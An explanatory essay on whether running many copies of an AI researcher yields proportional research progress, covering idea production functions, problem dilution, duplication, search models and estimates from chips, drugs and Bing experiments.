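# Do Research Problems Get Worse as AI Researchers Multiply?

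## Why adding researchers yields less than proportional progress

Research usually has diminishing returns, so doubling the number of researchers in a field, company or country speeds up progress but does not double its pace. Economists have studied this closely since the 1990s, largely because economic growth rates in rich countries stayed flat while their research workforces multiplied. It now also matters for AI companies, which have begun to give parts of their own research to AI models. A company can run many copies of the same model at once, so the number of artificial researchers could grow far faster than any human workforce has. How much the later ones would add is an open question.

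A laboratory that tries to grow from 100 researchers to 10,000 by recruiting people will run out of the best candidates early. Meta has reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to lure key researchers from rivals, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. In the same article, Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research suggests that perhaps only "double digits" of people drive the biggest AI innovations. If the laboratory instead had an AI model that did research as well as its best employee, it could start 10,000 copies, or running instances, of that model. All the copies would be equally able because they would have the same trained weights (the numbers that fix how the model behaves).

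By the time the 10,000th copy of an AI researcher starts work, 9,999 equally able copies have chosen their problems, and the promising problems may be taken. The new copy may also spend a week on an experiment that another copy has just finished.

### Three sources of loss

The human laboratory in this example suffers from talent dilution, the fall in average researcher ability when a workforce expands quickly. Both laboratories face problem dilution, the fall in the value of the marginal research problem (the one the last researcher added works on) as more researchers work at the same time. Both also face duplicated work, in which researchers reproduce a result that someone else has found or is about to find. Copying a model avoids talent dilution because every copy has the same ability, but it doesn't increase the supply of good problems. It may also make duplicated work more common, since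 copies of one model tend to have similar ideas.

Talent dilution is substantial among humans. The share of the American labour force working in research roughly tripled between 1960 and 2017, and Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by about 49% over the same period. Weighted by ability, then, the research share rose only about 1.5-fold. Research ability can't be observed directly, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from pay. People who left research for other work earned less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that researchers on the edge of leaving are weaker than average. They trace most of the decline to the expansion of college education; the sorting of graduates between research and other jobs raised average ability slightly. The estimate assumes that pay is a fair guide to ability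 and, for the decades before their survey data begin, that talent follows a particular distribution. It also describes a whole country over 57 years, so a single laboratory growing a hundredfold could fare better or worse.

In the discussion under *rebooting the singularity*, a 2025 forum post about a paper by Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, Kirk-Giannini imagines a machine that can duplicate Ava, a talented researcher at a top laboratory, and compares n copies of her with n new recruits. The recruits come from a limited pool, so on average they fall further behind Ava as more are hired. The copies bring no new training or background, but Kirk-Giannini does not expect this to hold them back much, because engineers can retrain and come up with fresh ideas. A commenter replied that a few extra Avas would raise output roughly in proportion, but that a large software company staffed only by Avas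 would be "a literal groupthink factory", because they would all share her blind spots.

The two are mostly talking about different losses. Kirk-Giannini's comparison is persuasive on talent, and the commenter's objection concerns what thousands of Avas would choose to do. The forecasting group AI Futures Project allows for the same possibility in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*: AI researchers could each match or beat any individual human and still do worse as a group, because they are less varied and miss the best ideas. (The essay then assumes, for its own purposes, that developers have solved this.)

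### Marginal and average

Much of the argument depends on the difference between the average researcher's contribution and the last researcher's. Suppose a laboratory has four problems, worth 10, 8, 6 and 4 units of progress, and assigns equally able copies of an AI researcher to them one at a time, starting with the most valuable problem.

| Copies at work | Added by the last copy | Total progress | Average per copy |
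|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 24 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 28 | 7 |

With four copies running, the average is 7, but the fourth copy adds only 4. If each copy uses resources worth 5 units, a manager who looks at the average will think the fourth is worth running, even though the laboratory loses 1 unit by starting it. The average falls slowly because it still includes the good problems at the top of the list.

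Duplicated work is even harder to see in an average. If the fourth copy repeats the third copy's problem instead of taking its own, total progress stays at 24 and the average falls only from 7 to 6, even though the fourth copy adds nothing. The copies are equally able in both cases.

### The idea production function

Economists describe the link between effort and progress with an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of technical progress from the amount of research effort and the level already reached:

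growth rate of A = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, such as the efficiency of AI algorithms. Its growth rate is the proportional change per year, so 0.5 means 50% a year. L is the amount of research effort at a given moment, which here is the number of copies. The constant c only sets the units. The parallel exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress responds to more simultaneous effort. Doubling L doubles the pace of progress if λ = 1, and increases it by less if λ is below 1. The fishing-out parameter β (beta) measures how quickly further progress gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas.

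The equation goes back to the economist Charles Jones. In an earlier model by Paul Romer, λ is 1 and β is 0, so the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, and doubling the researchers permanently doubles the economy's growth rate. *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) argues that such "scale effects" do not fit the record of industrialised economies, and proposes a modified version that does. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives the equation in the form above, with slightly different letters, and notes that researchers have since applied it to particular technologies such as computer hardware and medicine.

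Many economists use φ (phi) instead of β, where φ = 1 − β. They start from the number of new ideas per year, c · L^λ · A^φ, and dividing by A to get a growth rate lowers the exponent by one. When φ is between 0 and 1, existing knowledge helps researchers produce more ideas, but proportional progress still gets harder as knowledge accumulates. For example, if φ is 0.5, then β is also 0.5, and a fourfold rise in A doubles the number of new ideas the same researchers produce each year. The growth rate still halves, because the stock of ideas is four times as large.

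When progress is proportional to L^λ, where L is the number of copies and λ is the parallel exponent, the last copy adds λ times as much as the average copy (the derivative of L^λ is λ · L^(λ−1), and the average is L^(λ−1)). If λ is one half, a value chosen only for easy arithmetic, the last copy adds half as much as the average. Going from 100 copies to 10,000 makes progress 10 times faster rather than 100 times, and output per copy drops to a tenth.

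### Effort at one moment and difficulty over time

The parameters λ and β are easy to confuse because both make research look less productive as it expands. The parallel exponent, λ, describes the effect of many researchers working at the same time, when a copy may get a poor problem because its colleagues are busy with the better ones. Fishing-out, described by β, happens over time, as researchers solve the better problems and leave poorer ones for later.

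Suppose two laboratories start from the same technology, and one runs 10,000 copies for a day while the other runs 100 copies for 100 days, so each uses 10,000 copy-days. Under the equation, if λ is 1, they end at exactly the same level of technology, whatever β is. If λ is one half, the larger laboratory's effective effort is √10,000 × 1 = 100, while the smaller one's is √100 × 100 = 1,000, so the smaller one gets further. Fishing-out slows both laboratories but doesn't change which one gets further.

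Historical data rarely allow such a clean comparison, because research workforces and technology have grown together for decades, and either parameter could explain falling output per head. The easiest quantity to estimate from such data is the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research, which is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Erdil and colleagues show that when technology and research effort both grow at steady exponential rates, r is the first rate divided by the second. A world where λ and β both equal 1 has the same r as a world where both equal one half, so steady growth looks the same in each. But if the number of AI copies rose a hundredfold overnight, progress would become 100 times faster in the first world and 10 times faster in the second.

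This is why Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, asks for experiments that measure the returns to parallel effort separately. He suggests, for example, giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined task, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Fixing the period is a sensible start, but a large group that succeeds quickly will also reach the harder ideas sooner, and the analysis would have to account for that.

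### Stepping on toes

Jones and Williams (1997), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, call the case where λ is below 1 the "stepping on toes" effect and attribute it to duplication of effort. Each researcher, as a tiny part of the whole, takes the productivity of research as given and so sees constant returns, with twice the work producing twice the ideas. This may not hold for the whole economy, because one person's extra work may overlap with someone else's. Similarly, drivers in traffic don't consider the delay their own cars cause others.

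In *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Jones and Williams (1999) explain that more research effort "at any point in time" brings more duplication, which lowers average productivity. The duplication may be accidental, as when two researchers independently discover the same improvement to inkjet printing. It may also be deliberate, as in a patent race, where firms run parallel programmes because only the winner gets the patent. AI copies inside one laboratory don't compete with each other for patents, so deliberate racing should matter less there, but this doesn't prevent accidental duplication.

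Trammell explains why repetition is so much more wasteful in research than in manufacturing. A company that doubles everything in its factory will at worst make twice as many of the same robots. But a second blueprint of the same floor plan is worth almost nothing, since anyone can use the first.

Jones and Williams explain λ by duplication, but an estimate of λ will reflect anything that makes simultaneous effort less productive, including problem dilution. It can also reflect talent dilution when L measures headcount or spending. Erdil and colleagues note that even an economist who divides research spending by researchers' wages may miss that the marginal researcher is less productive than the average one.

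Ekerdt and Wu correct that error by adjusting research labour for ability, which raises the long-run growth rate that a broad class of models predicts by a factor of 1.85. In those models, long-run growth is inversely proportional to β, so the correction cuts β to a little over half its earlier value. On this estimate, weaker recruits account for nearly half of what looked like permanently rising difficulty.

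Part of the shortfall remained after accounting for talent, which is a reason to doubt that equal ability alone would make returns proportional. Ekerdt and Wu's equation fixes λ, the crowding parameter, at 1, so β includes the effect of any crowding in their data. Their result therefore cannot show how much of the remaining shortfall comes from crowding and how much from fishing-out.

An additional researcher can add less than the average and still be well worth having. In their 1997 paper, Jones and Williams concluded that the best level of research spending was at least four times the actual level, even after accounting for congestion.

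### What the answer affects

Forecasts of how fast AI could improve itself depend heavily on how much very large numbers of AI copies add to research progress. The central question in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* is whether, with the number of chips held constant, doubling the research effort on AI algorithms at least doubles their quality. If it does, better algorithms let a company run more or better artificial researchers on the same chips, those researchers improve the algorithms again, and the cycle continues until it meets some other limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likens efficiency gains to population growth for AI labour. In its model, as in Jones's, a fixed population of researchers cannot sustain exponential growth.

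*From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, at about tenfold a year. At that rate, after a little more than a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money, or somewhat fewer if growth from buying more hardware is left out. They would make research 18 times faster if λ is 1, and about four times faster if λ is one half. Some of the shift towards machine labour has already happened. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work by AI models had grown 100-fold in six months.

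Estimates of λ from human research range widely and may not apply to copies of an AI researcher. Copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training, which should help them avoid repeating each other. But their biases are much more alike than those of different people, which should reduce the benefit of adding more of them. If every researcher is equally able and the level of technology is fixed, does raising the number of copies from 100 to 10,000 make progress 100 times faster, because the human shortfall came from weaker recruits? Or does progress still fall short, because later copies take on less valuable work or repeat what others have done?

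## How the next-best problem changes as agents are added

The example of a laboratory with four problems extends to a pool of any size. At a single moment, with technology fixed, a manager ranks M open problems by expected value, which is the average progress one agent would make on each. Equally able agents again take one problem each, best first. With N agents, the marginal research problem is the Nth on the list, and total output is the sum of the first N values.

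Since the agents are equally able, any shortfall from proportional growth comes from the list of problems. The size of the shortfall depends on how quickly value falls from the top of the list, which can differ greatly between two lists with the same length and average value.

### Three lists of a million problems

Suppose the pool has M = 1,000,000 problems and the number of agents grows from 1,000 to 100,000. With so many problems, the list is close to a smooth curve. The 1,000th agent takes a problem at the bottom of the best 0.1% of the pool, and the 100,000th takes one at the bottom of the best 10%.

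How far value drops between those two points depends on the distribution of values. In a uniform distribution, values are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, so every problem in the top tenth is nearly as good as the best one. In an exponential distribution, each fixed step up in value cuts the number of problems by the same factor. In a Pareto distribution, or power law, each doubling of value cuts the number by the same factor, which leaves a few problems worth far more than the rest. The tail index a sets that factor. With a = 2.5, each doubling leaves 18% as many problems. Values are more unequal when a is lower.

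The table gives the results in units of the average problem in the pool.

| Values in the pool | Last problem with 1,000 agents | Last problem with 100,000 agents | Growth in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.0 | 1.8 | 95 times |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 2.3 | 42 times |
| Pareto, a = 2.5 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 16 times |

In the exponential case, the last problem is worth ln(M/N), where ln is the natural logarithm, and total output is N · (1 + ln(M/N)). Going from 1,000 agents to 100,000 raises total output from about 7,900 units to 330,000, while the value of the last problem falls to a third of what it was. In the Pareto case, it falls to 16%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has counted the open problems in AI research or put a value on each.

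The Pareto case leads directly to a formula for the parallel exponent λ. If m is the lowest value in the pool, the share of problems worth more than v is (m/v)^a. Setting this share equal to N/M gives the value of the last problem, and adding up the values from the first agent to the Nth gives total output:

value of the last problem = m · (M/N)^(1/a)

total output = constant · N^(1 − 1/a)

So λ = 1 − 1/a. With a = 2.5, λ is 0.6, and a hundredfold increase in agents multiplies output by 100^0.6, or about 16. The formula holds only when a is above 1. As a approaches 1, a few top problems hold nearly all the value, and further agents add almost nothing. No agent repeats another's work in this model, so the whole shortfall from proportional growth comes from problem dilution.

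The other two lists have no single λ. With exponential values, the effective λ falls from 0.87 at 1,000 agents to 0.70 at 100,000, so an estimate from a small group of agents would be too optimistic for a large one.

A bigger pool helps less than one might expect. If the laboratory found ten times as many problems with the same mix of values, total output in the exponential case would grow 55 times instead of 42. In the Pareto case output would be 2.5 times higher at both sizes, so it would still grow only 16 times. (This one-moment model leaves fishing-out aside.)

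### When agents rank problems badly

All of this assumes the manager knows which problems are best. If nobody can tell good problems from bad, each agent effectively picks one at random. The marginal problem is then as good as the average one no matter how many agents there are, so doubling the agents doubles expected output.

A laboratory that chooses problems at random gets proportional returns, but from a low base. In the Pareto example, perfect ranking gives 1,000 agents problems worth 16 times the pool average, and 100,000 agents problems worth 2.5 times the average. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 agents multiplies the random laboratory's output by 100, but that is still only 40% of the output with perfect ranking. Better research taste raises total output unless there are enough agents to work on every problem in the pool, and it makes the value of the marginal problem fall more steeply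 as agents are added. A low λ can therefore be a sign that agents are choosing well.

Returns from choosing problems at random grow in proportion to the number chosen only if the values of different problems add up. Sometimes only the best result counts, as when many agents look for the fastest version of one program. For such cases, Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, calculate how many research directions a group must try to have a given chance of including a competitive one, when nobody knows which are competitive. If one direction in 20 is competitive, the group needs about 14 for a 50% chance, about 46 for 90% and about 60 for 95%. The first 14 directions add 50 percentage points and the last 14 add five, although no direction looked better than another at the start.

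In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) tested how well current agents rank problems by giving six AI models seven recent papers on language processing. Working alone or as a team, each model proposed five small experiments per paper and ranked them, and separate agents then attempted all 415. In 38% of cases, the experiment ranked first was the one that three AI auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment proposed first did about as well, with a difference of 3 percentage points (95% interval from −8 to 15).

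Kanke had no human researchers to compare the agents with. The agents also knew that every experiment would run, so they had little reason to rank their ideas carefully. Five ideas from one agent about one paper probably differ less in value than the problems in a whole field, which makes them harder to rank. Even so, the result is much closer to random choice than to the perfect ranking in the table.

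Agents rank ideas better once they have some results to go on. Choi and colleagues' system sorts ideas into clusters, ranks the clusters by promise and sends some of the ideas to agents working in parallel. Across five programming tasks, its rankings correlated with the later scores at about 0.71 on average, and the rankings generally improved after the first rounds. On one task, speeding up a core computation in language models, removing the ranking step lowered the score from 90.5 to 87.9. The ranking could still be badly wrong within a cluster. In one round of a task on choosing training data, the top-ranked idea scored 0.119, while an idea ranked fifth of six in the same cluster scored 0.377 and tied the best result so far.

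Experimental results are a noisy measure of how good an idea is. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) selected ideas by the scores of programs that implemented them, then compared each winning program with fresh implementations of the same idea. With tight limits on the coding agents, the winning programs beat the baseline by an average of 0.48 accuracy points, and the fresh implementations beat it by 0.10. With looser limits, the average leads were 0.80 and 0.35. A good part of the winners' lead therefore came from lucky implementations. However, a few of the 18 classification tasks account for most of the gap between the winning programs and the fresh implementations, and on a typical task the gap was about 0.03 points.

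### Leaving the best problems too early

An agent can also rank its ideas sensibly and then give up on the best ones too soon. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. One was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data in a table have drifted from the kind of data a model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a leading conference, and both rejected it.

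The reviewers thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But each agent began with its most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on small or artificial datasets, and moved on to a less ambitious one when the test failed. As a result, the agents settled on their weakest ideas.

In the personas run, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration to compare three methods. It stopped after five hours and ignored the other two methods because the first had given some basic positive results. In the data-drift run, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left but never changed course again, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent, even though Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to explore for a minimum time.

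This evidence is thin, as it comes from two papers and five runs, two of which were pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading, and the core research team says it was already sceptical of imminent runaway self-improvement. The finding about early commitment depends less on the grades than on the agents' logs, which record when each idea was tried and dropped. A further run on the data-drift question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced most of the failures, although that agent ran out of money instead of leaving some unspent.

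A weak test can mistakenly remove a good problem from the ranked list. The agent then works on a worse problem while the better one is still unsolved, even if it is the only agent in the laboratory. Adding agents could help or hurt. One badly designed experiment could discourage thousands of agents from working on a good problem if they all read the same notes, but a single failure matters less if several agents test the problem separately.

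### Several agents on one problem

The model so far has allowed one agent per problem, but an agent may fail, and then a second attempt is worth something. Suppose each agent solves a problem with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n agents succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If solving the problem is worth V, the nth agent adds V · p · (1 − p)^(n − 1), because its success matters only if all the earlier agents fail.

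In this example, two problems are worth 10 and 4, and p = 0.2 for both. The first agent on the problem worth 4 would add 4 × 0.2 = 0.80. The next table shows how much each agent adds on the problem worth 10.

| Agents on the better problem | Chance that at least one succeeds | Added by the last agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.00 |
| 2 | 36% | 1.60 |
| 3 | 49% | 1.28 |
| 4 | 59% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.82 |
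| 6 | 74% | 0.66 |

The first five agents should join the better problem and the sixth should start on the lesser one, because even the fifth agent adds slightly more than the 0.80 that the first agent would add on the lesser problem. More generally, each agent should go where it adds most. At the best allocation, the last agent on every active problem adds about the same amount, which is known as the equal-margins rule.

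More agents can usefully work on a difficult problem than on an easy one. A problem worth 100 with a 1% chance of success per attempt has the same expected value for the first agent, 1, as a problem worth 5 with a 20% chance. An additional agent's expected contribution halves after about three agents on the easier problem and after about 69 on the harder one. A laboratory with some valuable but difficult problems could therefore add many agents before the expected contribution of the next one fell much, provided that their attempts were independent.

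Copies of one model are unlikely to meet that condition, because they tend to have similar ideas. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 research ideas with AI agents and found them more concentrated than human papers in the same areas. In the extreme case, every copy makes the same attempt. A second agent on the problem worth 10 then adds nothing, because it succeeds only when the first does, so it should work on the problem worth 4 instead. Two identical agents can produce an expected 2.8 at most, by taking one problem each, compared with 3.6 for two independent agents sharing the better problem.

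Partial correlation has a milder effect. Suppose all attempts on a problem succeed or fail together with probability c, and are otherwise independent. If c is one quarter, only three agents should join the better problem before one starts the other. If c is above one half, even the second agent should work on the lesser problem. Correlation therefore moves agents to worse problems sooner, even when the manager ranks and assigns perfectly.

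On the Pareto list with a = 2.5 and p = 0.2, independent agents assigned by the equal-margins rule produce about 40% more than the same number of agents whose attempts are identical. But in both cases output grows 16-fold as the number of agents goes from 1,000 to 100,000, because a Pareto list has the same proportions at every scale. In this model, correlated attempts lower output at every number of agents but leave λ at 1 − 1/a. The result assumes that the manager knows the attempts are identical and never puts two agents on one problem. Without that knowledge, the loss would be larger.

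### How unequal research projects are

Evidence from several fields suggests that a few projects produce most of the value. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007) reports that the values of new drugs fit a Pareto distribution with a tail index of about 2/3, which is so unequal that it has no finite average. It also notes that the extreme tail is hard to estimate reliably because it contains few cases.

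With an index a below 1 and perfect ranking, a few drugs would hold nearly all the value and λ would be close to zero. *Economy of scales in R&D with block-busters* starts from the same kind of distribution but concludes that returns per innovation increase with scale. The results differ because the paper assumes nobody can tell in advance which products will succeed. Each new product is a random draw, so a firm that makes more draws has a better chance of hitting a blockbuster. The typical total from N draws grows roughly as N^(1/a), so with an index of 2/3, a hundredfold increase in products would multiply sales about 1,000 times. Extreme inequality can therefore produce either very poor or very good returns to scale, depending on what researchers know before they start.

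The best data on this come from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) studied about 1,500 Bing experiments, each comparing a changed version of the product with the existing one on millions of users. It estimated a tail index of 1.15 for the main measure of success. A later overview, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019), uses about 1.3 and cites similarly unequal results from Facebook and eBay. The newsletter article *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes another version of the Bing study, in which the top 2% of ideas account for 74.8% of past gains.

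Bing's engineers found it very hard to predict which of these ideas would work and regarded them as about equally promising. Azevedo and colleagues calculate that testing more ideas, with fewer users for each, would raise gains almost in proportion to the number of ideas tested. If the engineers could instead have ranked the ideas perfectly in advance, an index of 1.3 would imply a λ of about 0.24, and testing 100 times as many ideas would have roughly tripled the gains. Azevedo and colleagues caution against applying their estimates to newer products or quite different settings, and AI research is a different setting from small changes to a mature search engine.

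For AI research itself, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much individual innovations reduced the computing power needed to train language models. It accounts for a 3,360-fold gain at the scale of 2023 models. Two innovations make up 88% of that gain on a log scale. The switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7. All the other innovations counted contributed a combined factor of about 2.6. The figures are extrapolated from experiments on very small models, and there are too few innovations to estimate a tail index, but a uniform list looks implausible.

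Gundlach and colleagues also found that the transformer's advantage depends on scale. In their experiments, it needed 7.9 times less computing power than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. An agent that ranked ideas by quick, small tests would have recognized that the transformer was good but badly underestimated how good. The improvements they tested also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. The ranked-list model adds up the value of each problem without allowing for overlap, so it may overstate what a large group of agents would achieve.

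Finished projects look more like a Pareto list than an exponential or a uniform one, and at Bing and in drug development the tail index is well below the 2.5 of the worked example. But λ depends on how unequal problems look before anyone works on them, and luck makes outcomes more unequal than expectations. An index measured on outcomes therefore gives only a lower limit on λ, about 0.24 in the Bing case. If agents couldn't tell in advance which problems were better, λ would be 1, and agents that choose their first experiments only a little better than chance should be closer to 1 than to the lower limit. As agents get better at choosing problems, any given number of them will produce more, but λ will fall. A laboratory that measured λ with today's agents would therefore overestimate how much its progress would multiply if it had a hundred times as many of the better agents.

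## How easy ideas run out over time and new ones appear

In the ranked-list model, agents choose their problems at a single moment. Over the following months they solve those problems, which then leave the list permanently. A larger workforce works down the list faster, so it reaches the poor problems sooner even if no two agents repeat each other's work.

Suppose a field has 12,000 problems with exponentially distributed values, and each takes one agent a month to solve. After six months, a laboratory with 100 agents has solved the best 600, and its next problem is worth 3.0 times the average. A laboratory with 1,000 agents has solved the best 6,000, and its next problem is worth 0.7 times the average. The larger laboratory has made only 4.2 times as much progress with ten times as many agents. But the smaller one will get as far in five years, using the same 6,000 agent-months.

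If the list of problems never changes, a laboratory saves no effort by working slowly. Working slowly helps only if good new problems appear in the meantime, because the smaller laboratory can move on to them, while the larger one has already spent its effort on poor ones. How much effort a sudden expansion wastes depends on how fast good new problems appear.

### Searching for a new record

Economists often describe depletion with Samuel Kortum's search model. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), Kortum set out to explain why American patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold. An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), gives the full derivation.

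Each idea in the model is a random draw from a fixed distribution of quality. Society uses only the best technique it has found, so a new idea counts only if it beats every earlier one. After n draws, the chance that the next draw sets a record is

1 / (n + 1)

The newest of n + 1 draws has a 1/(n + 1) chance of setting a record, because each draw is equally likely to be the best, whatever the shape of the distribution. The expected number of records in n draws is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows about as fast as the natural logarithm of n. On average, the first 100 draws produce about five records, and the next 9,900 produce fewer than five more.

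Suppose a laboratory has already tried 10,000 ideas and its 100 agents each try one more per day. It can expect about 0.01 records a day. If it expands to 10,000 agents, it can expect 0.69 records on the first day, about 70 times as many. By the hundredth day, after a million ideas, the rate is back to 0.01 a day. Over the 100 days, the larger workforce tries 100 times as many ideas as the original would have, and it can expect 4.6 records instead of 0.69. Attempts in this model don't interfere with one another, so the whole decline comes from depletion.

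How much each new record improves on the last depends on the tail of the distribution. With exponential values, the average improvement is a constant absolute amount, so it shrinks in percentage terms. With Pareto values, the average improvement is a constant percentage, and Kortum proves that no other distribution has this property. The table shows the typical best idea after different numbers of draws, as a multiple of the average idea for exponential values and of the worst idea for Pareto values.

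| Ideas tried | Expected records | Best idea, exponential | Best idea, Pareto (a = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 13.8 | 251 |

In the Pareto case, the value of the best of n ideas grows as n^(1/a), where a is the tail index. The growth rate is then proportional to L · A^(−a), which is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = a. A more unequal distribution has a lower a, so progress gets harder more slowly. Inequality had the opposite effect on the ranked list, where the manager knew which ideas were best. In Kortum's model nobody knows this, so there is always a fair chance that a much better idea remains to be found.

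Even with a Pareto tail, a constant number of researchers produces ever slower growth, because each day's draws are a shrinking share of all draws so far. Steady growth therefore needs a steadily growing workforce. This fits the pattern Kortum wanted to explain, but his model makes two strong assumptions, that researchers can't aim their search at neglected areas and that nothing they discover improves the ideas still in the pool. Kortum left out such spillovers for simplicity and says he has no prior belief that they are unimportant.

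### Chips, crops and the whole economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2017 paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues that a leading economics journal published in 2020, contains the best-known measurements of depletion. They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. They calculate that number by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. If ideas were no harder to find than before, a constant number of researchers would keep a technology growing at a constant rate.

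The clearest case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a steady growth rate of 35% a year. Over the same period, research effort rose 18-fold, so each unit of effort now contributes an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. The size of the drop depends on which firms' spending counts as chip research, but even the most conservative measure shows an eightfold drop.

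| Technology | Growth in research effort | Change in research productivity | Fishing-out (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18 times | down 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 23 times | down 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | 6 times | down 12-fold | 6.8 |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 23 times | down 41-fold | 3.4 |

The crop figures include only research on seeds. Adding research on pesticides and other crop protection shrinks the fall for corn to 12-fold. Cotton is the only crop for which this change turns a fall into a rise.

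Chips have by far the lowest β in the table, even though their research productivity fell by nearly 7% a year. The parameter measures the fall in productivity relative to the progress made, and chips progressed very fast. The industry used up its easy ideas quickly because it did so much research, but each doubling of chip density made the next only slightly harder. If a laboratory suddenly ran a hundred times as many AI agents, output per agent could fall steeply for the same reason, even if each advance made the next only slightly harder.

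These estimates of β assume λ = 1. When Bloom and colleagues set λ to three quarters instead, the annual fall in research productivity shrinks from 6.8% to 5.1% for chips and from 5.3% to 4.1% for the economy. Part of the measured fall may also be due to weaker recruits, as Ekerdt and Wu's correction for talent suggests.

### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) object that Bloom and colleagues never observe ideas, but infer their scarcity from slow growth. Fort and colleagues instead study separately how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth. They matched patents to confidential census records covering all American private-sector employers from 1977 to 2021. In the combined data, research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, as Bloom and colleagues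 would expect.

Patents per dollar of research rose, as did patents weighted by how often other firms cite them and counts of breakthrough patents. A firm's patenting also became more responsive to its own research spending. Doubling that spending was associated with about 20% more patents in the late 1970s and about 40% more by 2016 (elasticities of 0.26 and 0.48). Firms that patented more grew faster, and this link did not weaken. The part of firms' growth that patents don't explain did decline, especially after 2002.

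*The Rising Returns to R&D* reaches a similar conclusion for American manufacturing between 1976 and 2018 without relying on patents. It estimates that an extra dollar of research raised productivity by much more at the end of that period than at the start. It also finds that research results went out of date faster and that rivalry between firms increased. These changes could explain why more effective research did not speed up growth overall, since a firm has to keep inventing just to hold its position when rivals' new products make its earlier inventions obsolete.

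Patents are an imperfect count of ideas. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that firms' unpatented ideas could matter most and be getting scarcer. Their estimates are also correlations. The researchers suggest that some of the unexplained slowdown may come from firms gaining less from each other's ideas.

The criticism is strongest for the whole-economy figures, where regulation, demography or weak competition could hold growth down while ideas stay plentiful. The Economic Innovation Group, where Goldschlag works, concludes in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* that millions of AI scientists might therefore not produce a productivity boom. The criticism is weaker for chips and corn, where Bloom and colleagues measured the technology itself, in transistors and bushels per acre. A laboratory trying to make its algorithms more efficient is in a similar position to a chip maker. It may find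 as many ideas per researcher as before and still need more of them for each doubling of efficiency.

### How quickly AI software gets harder to improve

For AI software, the usual measure of returns to research is r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much research work. If r is 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much effort as the one before.

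Once AI systems do all the research, a value of 1 is the tipping point for the feedback loop described earlier, in which better software lets the same chips run more AI systems. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, illustrates this with a toy model that starts with one AI system writing one research paper a month. After two papers, the system is efficient enough for the same chips to run two copies, and the next doubling in efficiency allows four. The outcome depends on how many papers each further doubling needs.

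| Papers needed for each doubling | Months for each doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | Progress slows |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | Progress is steady |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | Progress accelerates |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows. In the top row, the difficulty triples each time the workforce doubles, an r of about 0.6. In the bottom row, it rises by only half each time, an r of about 1.7, and the months add up to a total of eight, after which software would in theory become infinitely good. In practice, progress would slow as it approached physical limits. The model also assumes that every copy adds a full paper a month, no matter how many are running.

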